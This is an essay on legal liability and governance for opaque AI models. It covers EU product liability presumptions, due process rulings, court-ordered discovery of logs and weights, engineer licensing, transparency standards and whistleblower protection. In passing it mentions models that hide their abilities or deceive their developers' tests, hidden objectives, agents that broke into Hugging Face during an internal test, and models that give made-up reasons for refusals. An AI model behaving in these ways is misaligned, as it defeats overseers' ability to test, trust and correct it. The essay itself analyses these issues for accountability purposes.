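Juries may not apply the Hand formula when they judge negligence. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on how people judge negligence, using language models as the subjects. As with the human subjects, the models' judgements depended much more on whether the conduct was normal than on whether the precaution was worth its cost. Legal doctrine gives more weight to whether the precaution was worth its cost. If juries do the same as the experiments' subjects, developers will benefit while few companies examine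 their models' internals, but those that don't will be at a growing disadvantage as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others make such examinations routine.

### A readable model as the safer design

In the United States, a claimant can also argue that a product's design is defective. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and whose absence made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts in other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

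A more examinable model could count as an alternative design, but the claimant has to explain how being able to examine it would have prevented her injury. For example, the developer might have noticed the fault, or a doctor might have seen that a recommendation relied on the wrong part of a scan. She also has to show that the readable model was practical. She could realistically do this for systems that work on tables of data, where rule lists have matched opaque models, and the developer's own record of its search for a readable model could be her best evidence. This argument is unrealistic for a frontier language model, because a court is unlikely to consider the computing cost of a weight-sparse version reasonable.

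She would do better to propose the same model with an inexpensive addition, such as a linear probe to detect a known kind of dangerous behaviour. The developer would struggle to argue that the probe cost too much, but it could still argue that the probe wouldn't have caught this failure.

Product liability law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so it is poorly suited to a claim by someone refused a loan. It therefore doesn't cover most of the decisions for which readable designs are most clearly available, such as lending and bail.

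### Europe's new rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A company that supplies a defective model as a component is liable alongside the company that built it into a product, and neither can exclude its liability to her by contract.

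Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. Austria's parliament had no government bill five days before the rules were due to apply, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dose that puts her in hospital. The dose might have been a fault or a sensible response to wrong information about her meal. She takes the maker to court, and the case could proceed like this:

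1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.
2. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also does so if the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
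3. If the maker discloses everything and she still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, she needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is *likely*. The court then presumes it.
4. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The third step matters most for opaque systems. According to the recitals (the explanatory introduction) in the Council of the EU's text, the complexity of machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings can both count as reasons for excessive difficulty. The patient doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. A developer that hands over billions of weights nobody can interpret may therefore strengthen her case for a presumption. To rebut the presumption, the developer needs evidence about what its model did, and it will have less if it built the model without considering how it could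 be examined.

The directive has weaknesses too. A maker has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes logs it never made. The recitals partly address this by saying that a product without legally required logging should be presumed defective, but that applies only where another law requires logs. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a patient can't win just by showing that another pump is easier to examine.

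Developers may also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. Courts are meant to judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the developer knew. The defence therefore fails if a published method would have found the flaw, even if the developer never tried it. It may succeed if no such method existed, which will often be the case for hidden objectives in large models. The defence should succeed less often as interpretability improves. For software that the developer still controls after release, the relevant knowledge includes later discoveries, so a developer that runs its model on its own servers has a reason to keep re-examining it. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product.

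The directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data, so it does not cover a wrongful refusal of credit. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims outside product liability, including some for discrimination, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a company's fault and its system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

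In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. One of them wanted the rules to also cover testing and development. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough, but that act does not entitle someone refused a loan to damages from the developer.

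### When the state uses the system

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This usually means that officials must give notice of their reasons and a fair chance to contest them. A claimant doesn't need to prove that a defect in the AI system injured her, only that the procedure was unfair.

In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to his sentence. The trial court had considered his COMPAS score, and he couldn't find out how the secret algorithm had calculated it. The supreme court held that he had received due process because he could see the score, check the information about him that went into it, and read studies that validated the system. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that one person's inputs and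 score can't show whether the score reflects his own circumstances, his membership in a group, or a mismatch between Wisconsin defendants and the people on whom the developer tested the system. The supreme court required every score to come with a written warning about these problems, but it gave Loomis no way to find out whether they had affected him.

Other claimants have done better. Houston's school district rated teachers with secret software from SAS and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities challenged a budgeting tool that had cut their state aid. Rane (2025), in *Position*, recounts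 that the state had discarded more than half of its data, built the tool from only 733 records, and estimated that it would give 15% of people too little money. The court rejected the state's claim of trade secrecy and found that its notices didn't let people work out why their budgets had fallen.

*Position* argues from cases like these that current AI cannot guarantee due process, so governments shouldn't use it where due process is required. The cases don't quite support a conclusion that broad. Idaho's tool ran on a spreadsheet, and experts could probably read COMPAS if its owner published it, so both disputes were mainly about secrecy and careless work. But the argument is stronger for large neural networks, because publishing their weights wouldn't give people a reason for the decision that they could contest.

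These rulings bind the government, not the developer. The Houston judge thought the proper remedy was to stop using the scores and keep SAS's trade secrets protected. The rulings affect developers only if public agencies stop buying systems they can't defend in court.

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin argue that courts and legislators should require the government to use AI that lawyers, judges and jurors can understand in criminal cases, unless it has strong evidence for an exception. They deny that this would reduce accuracy, for reasons Rudin gives elsewhere. Her evidence is good for predicting reoffending from tables of data but weaker for facial recognition, which works on images. Under their rule, a police force could seek an exception for an opaque system by presenting evidence that it identifies faces much better.

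Disputes over DNA software show why the government should have that burden. The program TrueAllele calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which defendants sought access to its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. A California court thought published descriptions of the method were enough, but a New Jersey court ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The New Jersey defendant could point to a similar program, FST, whose code another court had already made available. An audit had found that FST dropped some weakly informative data, an undocumented choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies offered to validate it.

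### What courts have ordered developers to produce

The defendant in *Pickett* was lucky that another program had already been opened for inspection. Cen and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which claimants must show why they need access to evidence before they can get it, but need access to show why. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares the outcomes of lawsuits over algorithms. Claimants without access to evidence succeeded in one case out of eight, while those with access had a success rate more than 75 percentage points higher. Eight cases are too few to measure a rate, and the true success rate without access could be above 50%. Judges may also grant access more readily to claimants whose cases are already strong.

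Courts have recently forced AI developers to hand over training data and chat logs, but much less from inside their models. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a January 2025 order that OpenAI give authors' lawyers a dataset used to train GPT-4. A year later, a New York court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reports. In March 2026 the same court ordered it to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter that blocks the copying of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs show how the model behaved without the filter, which outsiders can no longer observe.

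In January 2026, a Texas court refused to make OpenAI give its source code to Elon Musk's company X in an antitrust case (Perlman, 2026, *X Can't Access OpenAI Source Code In Antitrust Suit*). No court appears to have ordered a developer in 2025 or 2026 to give a claimant access to a frontier model's weights or activations.

In November 2025, two courts had to decide what a model's weights contain. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because they didn't store the photographs. A court in Munich held that an OpenAI model did contain certain song lyrics. It inferred this from the model's ability to reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts, so nobody had to locate them in the weights.

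The Munich case supports a suggestion by Cen and colleagues that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who can't get the weights might learn as much from user logs, unlimited queries and enough computing power to analyse the results. They propose that judges deciding what access to order start from what the legal claim requires, then consider proportionality and reasonable alternatives. This would work well for a claim that a lending model treats two groups differently, but less well for a dispute about whether a model hid its abilities during testing, since a model that deceived its developer's tests could also deceive the claimant's.

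Finding someone to examine a system may be as hard as getting access to it. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, artists wanted Ben Zhao, a computer scientist, to examine the defendants' confidential material. According to internetcases, the court refused because he develops tools that interfere with the training of image models, so the risk of competitive harm outweighed the artists' need for him. In his order upholding that decision, Judge Orrick (2025) acknowledges that it extends the idea of a competitor to an academic. The artists could still look for someone else, but people who can examine a model's internals tend to work for developers or build tools that developers dislike. Judges could avoid this problem by appointing a neutral expert.

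An expert's findings must also be reliable enough for a court to admit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether circuit-level evidence meets that standard. It analysed one model's behaviour on one task in 7,561 defensible ways. About 48% of the analyses located the behaviour in the model's early layers and 44% in its late ones. Two analysts who each picked a method at random would reach different overall conclusions 73% of the time. In court, opposing sides could each hire an honest expert whose findings supported their case.

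The result is a reason to doubt untested circuit diagrams, but less of a reason to doubt interventions. If an expert removes racial information from a lending model and counts the decisions that change, the other side can repeat the test. Courts could require experts to state their method and prediction before they see the outcome.

### Presumptions against untested or opaque systems

Under a presumption, the developer must disprove something the claimant would otherwise have to prove. Existing and proposed presumptions differ in how much the claimant must show before the presumption applies.

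| Source | When it applies | What the court presumes | How to rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, non-disclosure | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | Proof that it was not |
| European Union, complexity | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Contrary evidence, or proof that the difficulty is not excessive |
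| Rane, unpredictability | Any case about an AI system's behaviour | The behaviour is less predictable than a person's | Published analyses and independent tests with data that others can check |
| Rane, dangerous uses | A decision could seriously harm people | AI should not make it | The same evidence, with a review of each new use |
| Garrett and Rudin | The government uses AI in a criminal case | The system should be readable | Strong evidence for an opaque one |

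The non-disclosure rule is the easiest to justify because it doesn't assume that any interpretation method works, and a developer can avoid it by obeying the court. The complexity rule is fair to developers because the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely. *The Foreseeability Paradox* argues for more, on the grounds that ordinary people can't foresee how an AI system will fail, while its creators could find out but have little incentive to. That is a good reason to make developers produce their test results. The presumption against dangerous uses is harder to defend because it would put the burden of proof on the developer of a diagnostic system that saves lives, although the developer could rebut the presumption with good trials.

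Any presumption against untested systems also rewards developers for buying weak tests. The model in the earlier example has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, or $100 million in expected harm. If victims recover 80% of their losses when the developer did no examination, the developer expects to pay $80 million without one. An examination that costs $20 million and lowers the risk only to 0.9% prevents just $10 million in expected harm. But if victims recover only 10% of their losses once the developer has done an examination, its expected damages fall to $9 million, and it saves $51 million overall. A court should therefore lift the presumption only if the developer shows how often its test finds flaws of the relevant kind.

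### The incentive not to look

If an examination finds a flaw, the report can become the claimant's best evidence. A company that never examined its system can say it didn't know about the flaw. Court orders can reach private records. The March 2026 order that covered OpenAI's logs also covered parts of its president's journal. Kierans and colleagues use the term "strategic overlooking" for the way Japan's nuclear industry avoided uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster, and they fear the same could happen in AI.

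Ignorance isn't a complete defence to negligence, because a court asks what a reasonable developer would have found. But ignorance is still profitable if victims seldom win. The better examination in the earlier example costs $20 million and averts $30 million of harm. The developer saves only the share of that $30 million it would have had to pay in damages, so it profits from the examination only if victims recover more than two thirds of their losses. If they recover one eighth of their losses, the developer saves $3.75 million in damages, for a net loss of $16.25 million. This calculation leaves out reputation and fines, and assumes that the examination doesn't change anyone's chance of winning in court.

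The report is most damaging if the developer finds a serious flaw and releases the model without fixing it. If the developer fixes the flaw, the same report is evidence of care. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive not to look when they suspect a problem they can't afford to fix. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability, citing research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field said it would. Those are opinions about another industry, and nobody has yet shown that AI developers with better records pay less.

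Strict liability weakens a developer's incentive to avoid learning about defects, because a claimant doesn't have to prove what the developer knew. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, not knowing about a defect does little to protect a developer unless nobody could have found it.

*The Foreseeability Paradox* suggests safe harbours, which would protect developers from some liability if they are unusually open about dangers. A broad safe harbour would leave victims uncompensated and reward developers for running easy tests. A narrower one could stop claimants from using an examination report to prove fault if the developer fixed the flaw or told users and regulators about it promptly. A developer that hid a known flaw would get no protection. US federal courts already have a similar rule that generally stops claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence,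 so that owners aren't punished for making things safer.

A cap on damages is a cruder incentive. The US nuclear industry has had one since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap could reward AI developers for obtaining safety certification. They concede that a cap limits how much a developer pays but not how much harm the developer can do.

Courts can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. In US federal courts, a judge can usually tell a jury to assume this about lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve evidence normally begins only when a company expects a lawsuit, so a developer that deletes old models every month may have done nothing wrong.

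Record-keeping duties close that gap because they apply before anyone has been hurt. A developer that must keep working copies and logs can't choose which ones to preserve. These duties conflict to some extent with privacy, since logs contain people's conversations. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, warn companies about broad preservation demands and describe judges trying to balance the two. Keeping a working copy of a model threatens privacy much less than keeping millions of chats. It also lets a claimant's expert run the examination that the developer avoided, so the developer gains less by avoiding it.

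## Licences, codes, standards and protection for staff

A court learns that a developer skipped an examination only after somebody has been harmed and sued. The developer's engineers know much sooner, because they decide which training runs to log and see whether anyone looked at the activations before release. Some proposals therefore put the duty on engineers personally, and some laws protect those who report what they have seen.

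### A licence to build commercial AI

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes that people who build commercial AI products should need a licence, as doctors do. For example, she cites the hundreds of tools that developers built in 2020 to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its spread, some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools. None was ready for real patients, though some were already in use. Sharma blames engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to.

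Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence, just as a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. A federal board would decide borderline cases. Training a model would count as AI engineering, but compiling its data or testing it might not.

This exemption is awkward for examinability. Researchers may decide whether a model will reason in words long before it becomes a product, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. If the exemption covered a company's own research staff, it would leave out many of the people whose choices matter most. It could also leave out the developer of an open-weight model that banks later use.

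The board would include engineers and members of the public, and would set technical and ethical standards with professional associations. Sharma wants these standards to be as detailed as the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Thousands of experts spent six years on that manual, reviewing research, testing drafts in practice and inviting public comment. Interpretability methods have gone in and out of favour much faster than that, so the board would have to work more quickly or set only requirements that stay relevant for longer, such as record-keeping.

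Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and hold a formal hearing in serious cases. Penalties would range from extra training to fines, suspension or loss of the licence. Sharma admits that professions can be lenient with their own members, so she suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

The licence would also give an engineer grounds to refuse an order. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if the care would then amount to malpractice. Similarly, if the standards required engineers to keep a working copy of every released model, a manager who wanted a copy deleted would be asking an engineer to risk her career, and the engineer could take her licence to another employer. Sharma expects companies to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers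 a reason of their own not to give such an order. But this protection works only where the profession has a clear rule, and a manager might still find another licensed engineer who interprets the rule differently.

### Custom as a test and as a defence

In an ordinary negligence case, a court can find a whole industry's practice careless, as one did with tugboats that had no radios. Malpractice law usually applies a different test, called customary care, to doctors and lawyers. The jury decides only whether the professional departed from the customs of the field, which expert witnesses describe, and may not find the customs themselves unreasonable. A professional who follows the practice of a respectable minority in the field also meets the test.

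Bryan Choi, a law professor, considers whether this test suits AI developers in *AI Malpractice* (2024). He thinks it suits an occupation that meets three conditions:

- Its practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is uncertain.
- Some bad outcomes are unavoidable even when the work is competent.
- Society can't do without the service.

AI developers partly meet the first condition. They choose settings such as the number of layers largely by trial and error, but mostly within a narrow range that has worked before, so experts may eventually agree on objective standards. They clearly meet the second. Choi doubted in 2024 that they met the third, because AI services were not yet essential. He therefore favoured strict liability for now, which American law also applied to aviation in its early decades. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agrees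 with him about the near term.

Later that year, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi was more favourable to the malpractice test. He wrote that customary care was "arguably" a better fit than a single standard of reasonableness while practices were changing so fast. He also thought the test would help transparency, since experts would have to state in court what the industry's customs were.

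Developers have hardly any established custom for examining a model's internals. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use activations, but for different purposes and with different methods. Under a customary care standard, a developer that had never examined its model's activations could win its case by calling an expert to testify that many competent developers don't examine theirs either. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant could still argue that the whole industry should have been doing more. Treating developers as professionals now could therefore weaken the duty to examine internals, although it would strengthen the duty once most developers had adopted the practice.

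Narrower customs may form sooner. If other developers adopted OpenAI's rule against grading a model's reasoning in training, a company that ignored it would depart from custom, and a claimant would not need to prove that the rule's benefits outweighed its burdens.

Courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial losses, but Choi points out that this restriction doesn't apply to malpractice. Sharma adds that courts have let people sue accountants they never hired but whose negligent work they relied on. A refused loan applicant might therefore be able to sue a model's engineers, if a court accepted that they owed her a duty and she could show that they had departed from customary practice.

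The two scholars disagree about whether any of this requires a licence. Sharma expects courts to refuse to apply the customary care standard to an unlicensed occupation, and cites a 1992 ruling that computer consultants were not professionals in the relevant sense. Choi considers licences neither necessary nor sufficient, because courts first applied malpractice law to doctors when medical education and ethics were still rudimentary. His historical point is sound, but judges who follow the 1992 ruling will want something like a licence.

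### Doctors, civil engineers and 81 candidates

Sharma's main evidence that licensing works is the history of medicine. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and patients were suing doctors more than ever before. Reformers then campaigned for compulsory licences, while medical schools lengthened their courses and introduced demanding entrance exams. Care improved, but medical science was advancing at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from licensing.

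Medicine also shows the drawbacks of licensing. Sharma reports that state medical boards are short of staff and money, and that doctors have used their control of boards to limit competition. Licensing can spread well beyond dangerous work. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and states on average require cosmetologists to train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. An expensive AI licence could favour large companies, which can afford to train their staff, over the independent engineers Sharma hopes to help.

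Civil engineering has a way to hold one person responsible for a team's work. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. By Sharma's account, an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who put his seal on the final design was responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the training data to the last safety test.

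An engineer's seal on a building design means something because another engineer can recalculate the load on each part. Nobody can calculate whether a large model has a hidden objective, so an engineer who certified that it had none would be guessing. But she could honestly certify that the training records are complete, that the graders never received the model's reasoning, and that the published miss rates are the ones her team measured. An examiner could check most of these facts, and a false statement about any of them would be a clear case for a disciplinary board.

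Software engineers have already been able to get a licence, but very few did. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes licensing exams for American engineers. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that it approved a software exam after ten state licensing boards wrote in support. Professional bodies including the IEEE Computer Society helped develop the exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

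The first candidates sat the exam in 2013. NCEES counted 81 candidates over five sittings, or about 16 each time, and only 19 registered for the next one. Its rules require a review of any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. NCEES reviewed the exam and discontinued it after the April 2019 sitting.

Most American software developers can work without a licence, so the exam took time and money and gave them little in return. A compulsory licence would attract candidates, so the episode is weak evidence against Sharma's proposal. It is good evidence that a voluntary licence would fail and that employers would not demand one on their own initiative.

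Deciding what to put in the exam is harder. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it considered the step premature. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly wrote of licensing AI engineers, "I'm not sure it's feasible today" (*Licensing AI Engineers*, 2024). Examiners could write fair questions about record-keeping or why a probe needs testing on new kinds of data, but they could not yet mark an answer on how to prove that a model has no hidden objective.

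### What existing codes and standards ask

Under the ACM's current code of ethics, adopted in 2018, members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, they should reassess it frequently, "or it should not be deployed". The code does not require a model's weights or activations to be examinable, but its rule on unpredictable risks, read strictly, is close to the strongest version of the duty. Members should also report signs of danger, and may have to go outside the company if its leaders do nothing.

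The penalty for breaking the ACM's code of ethics is much weaker than the code's wording suggests. The ACM can expel a member who breaks it, but engineers don't need to be members to work. The code may still influence engineers who take it seriously, and it gives them a published text to cite in an argument with a manager.

IEEE 7001, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2021, is more specific. It covers the transparency of autonomous systems, including software that gives advice as well as robots. It considers five groups separately: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it sets levels from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. For a loan officer who uses an AI system to assess applications, the user levels would look roughly like this:

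| Level | What the loan officer gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example applications |
| 2 | Interactive training in which she can rehearse cases |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in another situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to what she needs to know |

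At level 3, a user could ask why the system refused a loan applicant, and at level 4 she could ask whether it would have approved the loan without the applicant's missed payment. The level 4 answer is easier to check because she can change the application and run it again. A system that answers questions well but keeps poor logs could score 4 for users and 1 for accident investigators, so a single overall score would hide an important weakness.

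The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, which rules out explanations that merely sound plausible. But it sets no maximum error rate and lets whoever applies it choose the level. A language model that generates a made-up reason for every refusal might appear to reach level 3 unless the assessor tested the reasons against the model.

In 2025, two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. They issue technical specifications when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. This one sets out what different people want from explanations, describes methods that may help, and gives guidance on using them at each stage of a system's life. A developer could use it to choose a method, but an examiner can't use it to fail a model because it sets no pass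 mark.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

No penalty follows automatically when a company ignores either document. A standard acquires force when somebody with power over the company adopts it.

A customer can do this by contract. A bank that buys a loan system could require level 4 for its loan officers and a high level for investigators. If the developer delivered less, it would breach the contract, and the bank could claim the agreed remedy. Outside auditors, such as those that six companies have promised the White House they will hire, could assess systems against the same levels. A contract may not protect loan applicants, because they aren't parties to it and the bank can waive a requirement that matters mainly to the people it refuses.

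Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption begins when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show for itself that its system meets the requirements. The wording of such a standard could in practice settle whether being "transparent enough" includes testing explanations against the model.

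Courts can use a standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Choi explains that departing from a well-made standard can help show that a developer was careless, and that violating it could even count as negligence in itself. Following the standard would be persuasive evidence of care, but not automatic proof.

Vague standards are risky for claimants because a developer could gain some protection by meeting them while doing very little. Choi criticises the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists explainability among its aims but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". A court could learn more from a standard that required developers to report how often their explanations were false.

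### Protection for staff who speak up

These rules are hard to enforce if people who know about a breach are afraid to report it. California's SB 53 has protected some of these people since January 2026. A developer of frontier models may not retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

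The protection is narrow. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who worried that nobody could examine a lending model would have to rely on other laws, such as an older California law that protects employees generally when they report suspected illegality.

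SB 53's protection for someone who reports a skipped examination may depend on what her company has promised. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the framework commits the company to examining a model's activations before release, skipping this step is a violation that she can report. Otherwise, she has to show reasonable cause to think that the omission created a catastrophic danger. Specific published commitments therefore protect staff as well as inform the public, but this also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

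In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and this protection has applied since August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report to the company or go straight to the authorities, and can go public in limited circumstances, such as when nobody acts on the report in time. If the company then dismisses the person who spoke up, it has to prove that it had another reason.

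But the directive protects people who report breaches, and building an unreadable model isn't a breach. An engineer who reports that her company kept none of the required technical documentation is alleging a breach, but one who reports that nobody understands the model may not be. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety code pointed out the limits of existing protection and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office. The office opened an anonymous reporting tool that November. An engineer can use it without first working out which article her employer may have broken, but in that case her anonymity protects her better than the law does.

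### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

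A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.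 Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an examiner. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting details that competitors or attackers could use, and an invitation to METR did not necessarily allow staff to share everything. But examiners depend on staff speaking candidly, and whatever the reason for these dismissals, an engineer who isn't sure what she may say will probably say less.

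SB 53 would not clearly have protected messages to METR. It covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't list private evaluators, even those the company has invited in. Legislators could add evaluators working under an access agreement and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

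Developers and examiners can already protect staff through a written access agreement. It could name the staff who may speak freely to the examiner, list what they must withhold, and send any dispute about a disclosure to an independent mediator before the developer disciplines anyone. The developer could still dismiss an employee who leaked secrets, and could much more easily show that the leak was the reason.
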